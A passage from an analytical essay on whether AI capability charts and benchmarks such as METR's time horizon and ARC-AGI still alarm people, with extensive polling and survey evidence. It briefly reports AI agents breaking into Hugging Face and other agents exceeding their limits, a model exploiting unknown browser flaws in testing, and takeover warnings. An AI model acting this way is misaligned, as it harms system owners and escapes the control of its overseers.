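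ARC Prize also published a prediction that failed. Before the launch, its staff expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the more helpful harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported this prominently. The foundation originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard, but it will now publish results from developers' own harnesses beside the standard ones, which makes the AI systems look better.

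ARC Prize's record on what a pass would mean is less clear. The foundation says it stated plainly at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But in April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described the test as a warning of AGI's arrival and attributed that claim to the foundation. Chollet himself was more careful, saying that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize still says so. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself. Until it publishes one, its claim that something is still missing is not a prediction anyone can check.

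A low starting score on a new version shows little, because ARC Prize chooses puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". How long the scores stay low is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before OpenAI's o3 reached roughly 80% in late 2024. According to *Summits and Goalposts*, models took about a year to approach human level on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. Three tests of different difficulty are weak evidence of a trend, but someone could reasonably discount each result and still find the shrinking intervals alarming.

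People also change their criteria to make a machine look more impressive. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, but according to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no score for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because it is good at puzzle games has replaced that criterion with an easier one. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI against several rival definitions. The claim held under a definition based on performing tasks, but not under definitions based on learning efficiency or a human-like range of mental abilities. He recommends checking who wrote a definition, who profits from the result and who may revise the definition. That seems sensible both for companies that announce AGI and for critics who deny it.

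### Weak evidence of intelligence, strong evidence of danger

Chollet writes that a task score is still a perfectly good measure if doing that task is all anyone wants from the system. This exception matters a great deal for alarm because some tests directly measure the ability people fear. Chess was a stand-in for reasoning, but if the worry is that AI will break into computers, a test of breaking into computers measures that ability itself.

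OpenAI reports that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a threshold in the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. Expert testers found that, with its usual safeguards off, Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in well-protected browsers.

Some discounting is still justified. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but models may have seen older flaws in their training data. OpenAI therefore built a version from flaws reported in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39% on it. The new flaws may also have been harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole gap. Even for a reader who rightly discounts the perfect score, 39% is still frightening, because OpenAI's first published figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version was 5.5%, and Astra found and used two previously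 unknown flaws during the test.

Marcus's objection about reliability is also weaker here. A company that sends work straight to customers has little use for a model that fails half the time, but an attacker can often just try again. Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Four independent attempts would raise a 50% chance of success to 94%. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on one attempt and only 68.7% within four. Astra went from 88% to 99.2%.

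## The case that progress charts keep their power to alarm

METR published its time-horizon chart in March 2025. A year later the chart was drawing more attention than before, which suggests that people who follow AI had not quickly got used to it.

### How the chart's audience grew

At first the graph's audience was mostly people who forecast AI. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that week that it was perhaps the most important piece of evidence that very capable AI could arrive soon. That spring Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, described it as very popular among forecasters and on social media, and was somewhat surprised that it had reached the Financial Times.

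By January 2026 Witkin was complaining that researchers, engineers and businesspeople had reposted the graph "to death". He quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. In April a New York Times article, reprinted by The Star, described an obsession with the chart that had spread to Wall Street, where some people said, only half joking, that it was holding up the world's stock markets. The reporter left METR's office with an "uneasy sense" of what would follow if the measurements were even roughly right.

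In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart at 16 hours or more. According to Marcus, panic overwhelmed Twitter within a couple of days, and even Peter Wildeford, a forecaster he considers usually sober, joined in. By late November, ErnestScribbler could introduce the chart to readers of the forum LessWrong with "You've all seen it."

These are writers' impressions, and someone writing an article about a chart has a reason to call it important. The growth may also come from newcomers. Suppose the chart alarms 1,000 people in its first year. In the second year, 800 of them get used to it, but 5,000 others see it for the first time and are alarmed, so the number of alarmed people rises to 5,200. The chart's reception shows that it could still alarm people in 2026, but they may not have been the people it alarmed earlier.

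### Exponential growth bias

People may also stay alarmed because they keep underestimating growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend growing series by intuition. One series was a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should be about 22,000. Adding the latest yearly increase, 93, five more times gives only 613.

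Most people were closer to the second method than to the first. It was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. They underestimated growth with graphs as well as with numbers, and the error got worse as the growth got faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers. Wagenaar and Timmers found in 1978 that showing people more points from the same curve did not help either, which matters for a chart that gains a new point every few months.

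METR's figures show how the bias would affect a forecast. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a gain of about two and a half minutes a month. At that pace, it would have reached an hour and a half by February 2026. Doubling every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper, it would have reached about three and a quarter hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. That figure is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its range, five hours, is above both forecasts.

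Redrawing the straight line after every reading doesn't solve the problem, because the shortfall in hours keeps growing, as the earlier model of surprise showed.

The bias should matter less to METR's regular readers, who can see the trend line, than to someone who only hears each new figure on the news. It makes each figure more shocking to her, but it also leaves her less worried between figures than she would be if she could see what was coming.

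### Logarithmic and linear axes

The logarithmic axis of METR's main chart changes how the growth looks. The table shows where four models would appear on two charts 12 centimetres tall, one with a linear axis that starts at zero and one with a logarithmic axis that starts at GPT-4.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 0.1 cm | 0 cm |
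| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 1.0 cm | 6.4 cm |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 3.6 cm | 9.3 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 12.0 cm | 12.0 cm |

Todd printed both linear and logarithmic versions of the chart in 2025, presumably because the linear one shows more quickly what doubling means. Most of the rise on the linear chart comes in the last six months, while more than half of the rise on the logarithmic chart had happened by February 2025.

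Many readers don't notice whether a chart's axis is linear or logarithmic, or misunderstand what the scale does. One commenter on Marcus's May essay claims that the logarithmic scale makes linear progress look exponential, and that a linear axis would show only steady, incremental gains. This is backwards, since the same points rise much more sharply on a linear axis.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when newspapers printed both linear and logarithmic graphs every day, researchers tested how the choice of axis affects readers. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano et al., 2020) reports that about 84% of Americans shown a linear graph could correctly say which of two weeks had more deaths, compared with about 41% of those shown a logarithmic one. *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) reports that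 people who saw logarithmic graphs predicted the growth less accurately, thought the disease less dangerous and were less willing to support measures against it. Teaching them about the two scales reduced these effects but did not remove them.

A Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues (2020), however, found that the scale made no difference to support for confinement, perhaps because people already had firm views about lockdowns. Most people have thought much less about AI time horizons, so the scale could matter more on charts of those, but the pandemic experiments can't establish that.

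If the results carry over, METR's usual chart makes the growth look smaller than it is to the general public, and a linear version would alarm them more and might keep doing so. GPT-5 would have been at the top of a linear chart in August 2025, but less than a third of the way up six months later. As long as the doubling continues, each new leading model makes the earlier ones look small, so the steep rise always seems to have just begun.

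The logarithmic charts that specialists use show a change in the trend more clearly than linear ones. When the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, the line on a logarithmic axis visibly steepens, whereas on a linear axis both rates look like a sharply rising curve.

### Forecasters are still surprised

Even people who understand logarithms and study AI for a living can underestimate its progress. Todd's post used METR's trend line to project that AI would manage tasks of several weeks by late 2028. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about one week. Even if that length doubled only every seven months, the older rate, it would reach three weeks in about August 2027, more than a year before Todd's date. He had noted that the latest trend was faster, but he based his projection on the slower one.

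The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it similarly wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress.

A clearer case came in November 2026, when METR reported on eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR had test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three that were better than anything the public had seen. When the scores were plotted over time, the slope roughly doubled around October 2025. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice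 as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times).

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Zvi was not surprised. He thought the companies had been saying as much for months, and that anyone who now had to change their mind a lot had made a mistake earlier.

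People did change their minds, though. Rodriguez called it possibly the scariest AI report she had ever read. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists prominent forecasters who brought their predictions forward. One of them, Paul Christiano, warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Zvi asks, with some exasperation, whether these forecasters are really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. Apparently they are, even after looking at similar graphs for years.

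Experts also overestimate AI progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, had AI completing tasks several months long by about now. Naam reports that, on real work, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that the scenario overestimated the length of tasks AI could complete by more than a hundredfold. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump in Mythos's scores on another index into a time horizon of 87 hours, above METR's range of 8.5 to 55 hours for the model.

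So experts have not fully absorbed the trend, and new readings can still change their views substantially. But a new reading won't necessarily alarm them. A forecaster who expected 87 hours could reasonably feel relieved on seeing METR's figure.

### The people who see the charts most

If repeated exposure dulled people's reactions, the effect should have been strongest at METR and the AI companies. In April, the New York Times asked METR's researchers how likely it was that AI would start improving itself in a runaway "intelligence explosion" that year. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to about 10%. Chris Painter, METR's president, said it was the first year it felt as if AI research might be automated within the year. The latest readings had made that possibility feel closer to him, even though he had been looking at the chart for as long as anyone.

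In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of AI development. These employees see progress charts constantly, often with data points that nobody outside their companies has seen. Familiarity with the charts does not seem to have made them indifferent.

The charts may not have caused their concern. Some people take jobs at AI companies because the technology already worries them, so an engineer whose concern was 8 out of 10 when she arrived in 2023 might sign the letter in 2026 with the same level of concern, whatever the charts showed in between. Employees also use unreleased models every day, and watching a model finish in an afternoon what used to take their team a week probably affects them more than a chart does. OpenAI's agents also broke into the AI company Hugging Face that same month, which may have added to their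 concern.

The 1,100 signatures also don't show what most employees think. The largest AI companies have thousands of staff, and many who didn't sign may have become used to the trend or may never have found it alarming. A researcher could learn more by comparing signatures from safety teams with those from teams such as sales, or by asking the same employees every few months what had changed their minds. The letter is good evidence that people can see a great many charts and remain very concerned, but weak evidence that each new chart still adds to their concern.

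### Excitement, and breaks in the trend

Much of the attention to METR's chart comes from excitement rather than alarm. The New York Times describes companies competing for the highest time horizon and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope that the line will keep rising. An investor with shares in a chip maker may check the chart more often than any safety researcher and be delighted by every new point. The Times article compares the chart to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe.

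There is some evidence from outside this circle, though it is thinner. The Swedish news site Omni reported METR's findings about Anthropic under the headline *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* ("New AI report arouses terror"). The article quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who feared that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. The headline doesn't measure how Swedes felt, but general readers were at least hearing about the findings.

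The November reaction also fits the habituation view very well, because METR had just reported a change in the trend at Anthropic. In METR's next publication, on 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the time-horizon chart, and the exponential trend had continued. Newsroom America covered this calmly, with a headline about AI's weakness at judgment, whereas the change in trend had brought a headline about terror that same month. Two news stories are limited evidence, and AI that builds better AI is a frightening subject at any speed.

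The panic in May is harder to classify. Mythos came about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon had kept doubling every 89 days, METR's figure for the period since 2024, it would have grown from 12 hours to about 19. A doubling every seven months would have given about 15. METR's reading was at least 16 hours, which was no break from the faster trend and a modest one for anyone who still expected the slower, and METR's range was wide enough to include both predictions. Marcus pointed out that Mythos was not far off trend on a broader index either. So people may have panicked at a reading that was roughly on schedule, which would count against habituation. But they were also reacting to the news that METR, for the first time, could not measure the best model properly.

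The most direct testimony for habituation concerns products. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates", which they thought made it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI was improving. To restore that sense, they cited figures of the kind METR plots, including the rise in the time horizon from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to more than two hours in August. They had evidently noticed people getting used to AI but still expected the numbers to impress policymakers.

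### When the tests run out of hard tasks

A chart can lose its force even if nobody gets used to it. METR can place a model accurately on its chart only if its test suite contains tasks that the model usually fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

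Mythos then used up most of the suite's remaining range. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR stopped giving precise estimates above that length. METR said the suite could still identify a much more capable model, but couldn't reliably measure how much more capable it was. If the next three models had true horizons of 20, 80 and 320 hours, and the chart showed each as "at least 16 hours", a casual reader would see a flat line while the true horizon rose sixteenfold.

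In May the lack of hard tasks alarmed people, but it probably wouldn't alarm them again. The first model that is too capable for the chart to measure is news. If the next five are too, readers learn almost nothing from each one, and reporters have no new number to print.

Harder tasks are slow and expensive to produce. To time three people on a task that takes a month, or about 160 hours, METR would have to pay for twelve weeks of skilled work, and many professionals could not finish the task. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about the chart's shortage of hard tasks, argues that few programmers can do a true 16-hour task and that many supposed ones are two eight-hour tasks joined. A chart extended with joined tasks would show that models can keep working for longer, which is less impressive than solving a harder problem.

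The longer tasks in METR's November update restored the line for the time being. In one of the update's tests of judgment, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. For now, people still have to write the harder tests themselves while the models keep improving.

Anyone can look at METR's chart and see roughly how fast the line is rising. Without a chart, the public has to rely more on investigations like the one at Anthropic. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speedup, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the published report. Rodriguez notes that METR admits readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

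## What surveys and experiments show about public concern

Outside the small group of forecasters and AI company staff, the evidence comes mainly from opinion polls. A few pollsters have repeated the same question for years, while the best models went from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours. Each poll measures the level of concern, so the only way to estimate alarm value is to compare that level across successive polls. Most respondents have probably never seen METR's chart.

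### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. They can answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

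| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT introduced the public to language models. The time horizon grew at least 270-fold, or about eight doublings, between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, but the national figure was 52% in both years. If each doubling had added just one percentage point, the figure would have reached 60%, an increase far larger than the survey's 1.8-point margin of error.

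Local politicians also became more worried about AI around the time ChatGPT was released. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. The researchers can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT. They thought it reasonable to expect more jumps in support for regulation, since AI tends to advance suddenly. Pew had recorded no second jump in concern among the general public by June 2026.

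But the flat national figure is an average of groups that moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%, dropping in every survey. The older group mostly moved to the middle answer, and the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%.

Some of this could happen without anyone changing their mind, because people move between age groups. About a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 had been too young for the 2023 survey. If the other three quarters had stayed at 42%, 94% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the group up to 55%. That is hard to believe, so it follows that many young adults must have become more worried. About a fifth of the group aged 50 to 64 were newcomers. Even if none of them had been more concerned than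 excited, the figure would only just have fallen to 47% if the rest had not changed their minds, so some older people must have become less worried. The figures for each age group are less exact than those for Pew's full sample because they are based on fewer people, but the changes are too large to be only noise.

### Why the national figure stopped rising

One explanation is that most people never noticed how fast AI was improving. In April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how AI compares with professionals at 22 kinds of work, and how it will compare in ten years. About 34% thought AI was already better at creating software, and 37% thought it would be in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. The largest increase was nine percentage points, for diagnosing illness. People who expect so little to change in ten years can't have got used to a chart line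 that doubles several times a year.

The same respondents were less sceptical about AI in general. 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so eventually. They may believe in rapid progress without applying it to particular jobs, or some may have got bored with a long list and repeated their earlier answers.

YouGov's respondents also volunteer for its panel, while Pew recruits its panel at random. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves opt-in polls out of its comparison of AI surveys because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its panel the same question, 3% agreed. YouGov weights its results to match the population, which reduces this kind of error but can't remove it.

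Habituation could also produce a plateau, and a few people describe something like it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, who expects AI to keep progressing and adds, "So the speed doesn't really bother me." The falling concern among people about her age would also fit habituation. But people who are used to a trend shouldn't be surprised by it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 38% said it was moving about as fast as expected and 8% said slower. Quinnipiac phones numbers at random, so this is better evidence than an opt-in poll, though it relies on people remembering what they used to expect.

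Americans' answers to other questions about AI kept changing after 2023, which suggests that they had not simply made up their minds that year and stopped listening. Quinnipiac found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of the rise came from people who previously had no opinion, whose share fell from 18% to 11%. Pew also found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

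Pew's question may not pick up the kind of concern that a capability chart might cause. Suppose a man is worried about AI at work in 2023, and by 2026 is afraid that it will escape human control. His concern may have risen from 6 out of 10 to 9, but he gives Pew the same answer both times. Another person might fear the most advanced models but like the chatbot that helps with her tax return, so she may well tell Pew that she is equally excited and concerned about AI in daily life.

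Pew's middle answer probably explains more of the difference between the polls than the words "daily life" do. Quinnipiac also asks about daily life, and its figure rose by 11 points in a year when Pew's barely changed. Quinnipiac makes people choose between harm and good unless they decline to answer, whereas 37% of Pew's respondents took the middle option in 2026. Roser also finds that many people take a middle answer when pollsters offer one. Someone who went from mildly hopeful to mildly worried could stay in Pew's middle category but would switch sides in Quinnipiac's poll.

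Habituation may explain some of the decline in concern among older people, but the rest of the plateau probably has more to do with the survey question and how few people see the trend.

### Experiments that gave people information

Polls can't show what caused a change, but experiments can, by giving some people a piece of information and comparing them with others who did not get it. Menon and Zhang ran their experiment in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, and found that news that powerful AI was close did not alarm people much. According to UC Merced, three groups read that experts expected machines to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. Each of these groups was given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's would be automated, and rated how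 worried they were about losing work.

Taken together, the groups that had read a date were modestly more concerned about unemployment from technology than the group that had not. When each date was considered separately, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. If closer threats were more frightening, the earlier dates should have had a larger effect. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. None of the dates changed support for policies such as retraining or a basic income.

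If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. With groups that small, a difference between two percentages near 50% has to be almost 6 points to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Menon and Zhang also gave people a forecast instead of a chart of what models have already done, and a forecast is easier to dismiss.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings about AI would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

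Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives.

Because people had to choose between messages, the scores are only relative. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had frightened everyone. Each theme had only three messages, so wording can matter a great deal, and a single unpopular message pulled down the mental health score. The researchers wanted to find ways of mobilising the public, so they measured persuasiveness, not concern. Still, their results suggest that a chart of AI capabilities must be linked to people's lives, such as their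 jobs, before it moves them to act.

A small, informal experiment in 2024 came closer to measuring how much an argument alarms people, because it tracked changes in the same people's views. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main round. They estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%.

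Several details make even this small effect doubtful. In the main round, only about 45 people read each of the eleven arguments. One of the eleven was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and participants rated it among the most compelling. Results also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. In an early round, the researchers printed counterarguments below each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

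The argument from expert opinion did worst. Many people may have found it reassuring because they learned that experts put the risk at around 5%, which was lower than they had thought.

Among the three experiments, those that measured reactions to a first exposure found only weak ones, so there may have been little for habituation to reduce. However, none of the experiments showed participants a progress chart.

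### Did the incidents of 2026 do more?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents did some of what people had warned about. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and more reports of agents exceeding their limits followed. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), current and former Anthropic employees then warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. These were possible focusing events, although no picture of them was as simple as the map of the ozone hole.

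Some earlier evidence suggests that a concrete event can draw more public attention than a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues examined internet searches after several famous appeals, including a 2023 statement by AI experts about the risk of extinction. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager. The incidents of 2026 involved computer systems rather than a grieving family, so they may have affected people less.

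Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June, just before the incidents, so it can't show their effect. Quinnipiac provides the best comparison because it asked random samples the same question before and after the incidents. Its second poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has the same title as the first and came out on 30 September. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. A two-point difference between polls of this size could easily be chance, so the incidents had no visible effect on this answer.

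In the same September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. There appears to be no earlier result for this question, so we can't tell how much of the concern was new. The two answers are also compatible, since a person can fear what AI might do to humanity in twenty years and still expect it to help with their shopping this week.

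In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. An event that had fixed public attention on rogue agents would probably have produced a narrower gap, though again nobody seems to have asked this question before July.

Two more polls with random samples date from October. In one, by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, the Los Angeles Times reports. In the other, by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, 17% called AI an extremely bad thing for society and 2% an extremely good one, according to Roser. In a May survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 9% took a positive view of AI. Each poll provides a single measurement and the wording differs between them, so together they confirm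 that Americans are worried but can't show a change over the summer.

Differences in polling methods can create a false trend. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% gave that answer in a May poll by The Economist and YouGov. The October figure, from after the incidents, was 64%, but the May poll used an opt-in panel and the October poll did not, which could account for the whole seven-point difference.

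### Repeated readings from opt-in polls

Unlike the random-sample surveys, opt-in polls include a repeated question about extinction. Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. If YouGov recruits respondents in much the same way each time, changes in its results may be informative even if the percentages themselves are wrong. The table shows the combined share who were very or somewhat concerned.

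| YouGov poll | Concerned about the end of the human race |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The 2023 figure comes from YouGov's second poll on the subject that year, the late 2024 figure from MarketingProfs, and the two 2025 figures from YouGov (2025). Each poll has a margin of error of about four points. In these polls, concern fell after the first burst of attention to ChatGPT but had recovered before the incidents of summer 2026. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 and was 46% in April 2026.

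YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress and incidents, so neither habituation nor alarm at new abilities explains why only liberals became more worried.

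Politics is a more likely reason. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and Hatz and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to follow their own party's politicians on divisive issues. The random samples also show a gap between the parties, though a smaller one. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In October, about three quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Without a YouGov figure for liberals from just before July, we cannot tell whether the incidents added to their concern.

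Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In Public First's online poll for Politico in mid-September, in the middle of the warnings, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze. The greater worry in the September poll doesn't show that fear grew, because someone who sees a "significant risk" of something need not think it likely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but a single poll can't show whether that worry had grown.

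None of these polls is recent enough to show how the public reacted to METR's November report on Anthropic.

### What each position predicted

In two polls, people who said they knew a lot about AI were more worried than others, the opposite of what we would expect if following AI progress closely made people used to it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In YouGov's poll from late 2024, 49% of self-described experts were worried about the end of the human race, compared with 36% of people overall. But worried people may read more about AI, and some people may overstate what they know. The Quinnipiac respondents who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to be very excited about AI, so they may hold stronger opinions.

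The fall in YouGov's figure between 2023 and 2024 fits habituation better, as does Pew's plateau. But the later rise, from 36% to 45%, came when people had been hearing about AI for even longer. Habituation could still be right if something new revived their concern, but this explanation makes the theory hard to refute unless it also predicts which events will have this effect.

People who think discounting is mostly correct would expect the public to ignore test scores and worry about effects they can see. The results on jobs fit this fairly well. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in the year to March 2026. Among people with jobs, the share concerned that their own would become obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In YouGov's opt-in polls, by contrast, the share of workers worried about losing their own job or hours has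 stayed at about 35% since July 2023. Much of the concern about work is still about the future, since only 2% of YouGov's respondents said in April 2026 that they had already lost a job, hours or pay because of AI.

The public's fear for human survival doesn't fit this view well. Nearly three quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about extinction by AI, even though nobody has experienced anything like it. And only 8% say AI is developing more slowly than they expected, so very few people seem to think it has fallen short of its promises.

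If charts still alarm people, concern should have grown along with the time horizon, at least among those who see them. The time horizon doubled eight times while Pew's national figure did not change, which is strong evidence against any simple link for the public as a whole. It is little evidence about regular readers of METR's chart, because no pollster has questioned them separately. Rising concern among adults under 30 is consistent with charts still causing alarm, but McClain and Park connect it with fears about work, and the share of that group who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

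Public demand for action on AI is high, whatever its cause. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But much of this demand existed before the summer. In March, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier.

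People can also hold these opinions without giving them much weight. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still left AI off their list. Jain's figures date from just before the incidents. Polling the same voters again could show whether the summer moved AI up their list, even if it did not make them more afraid.
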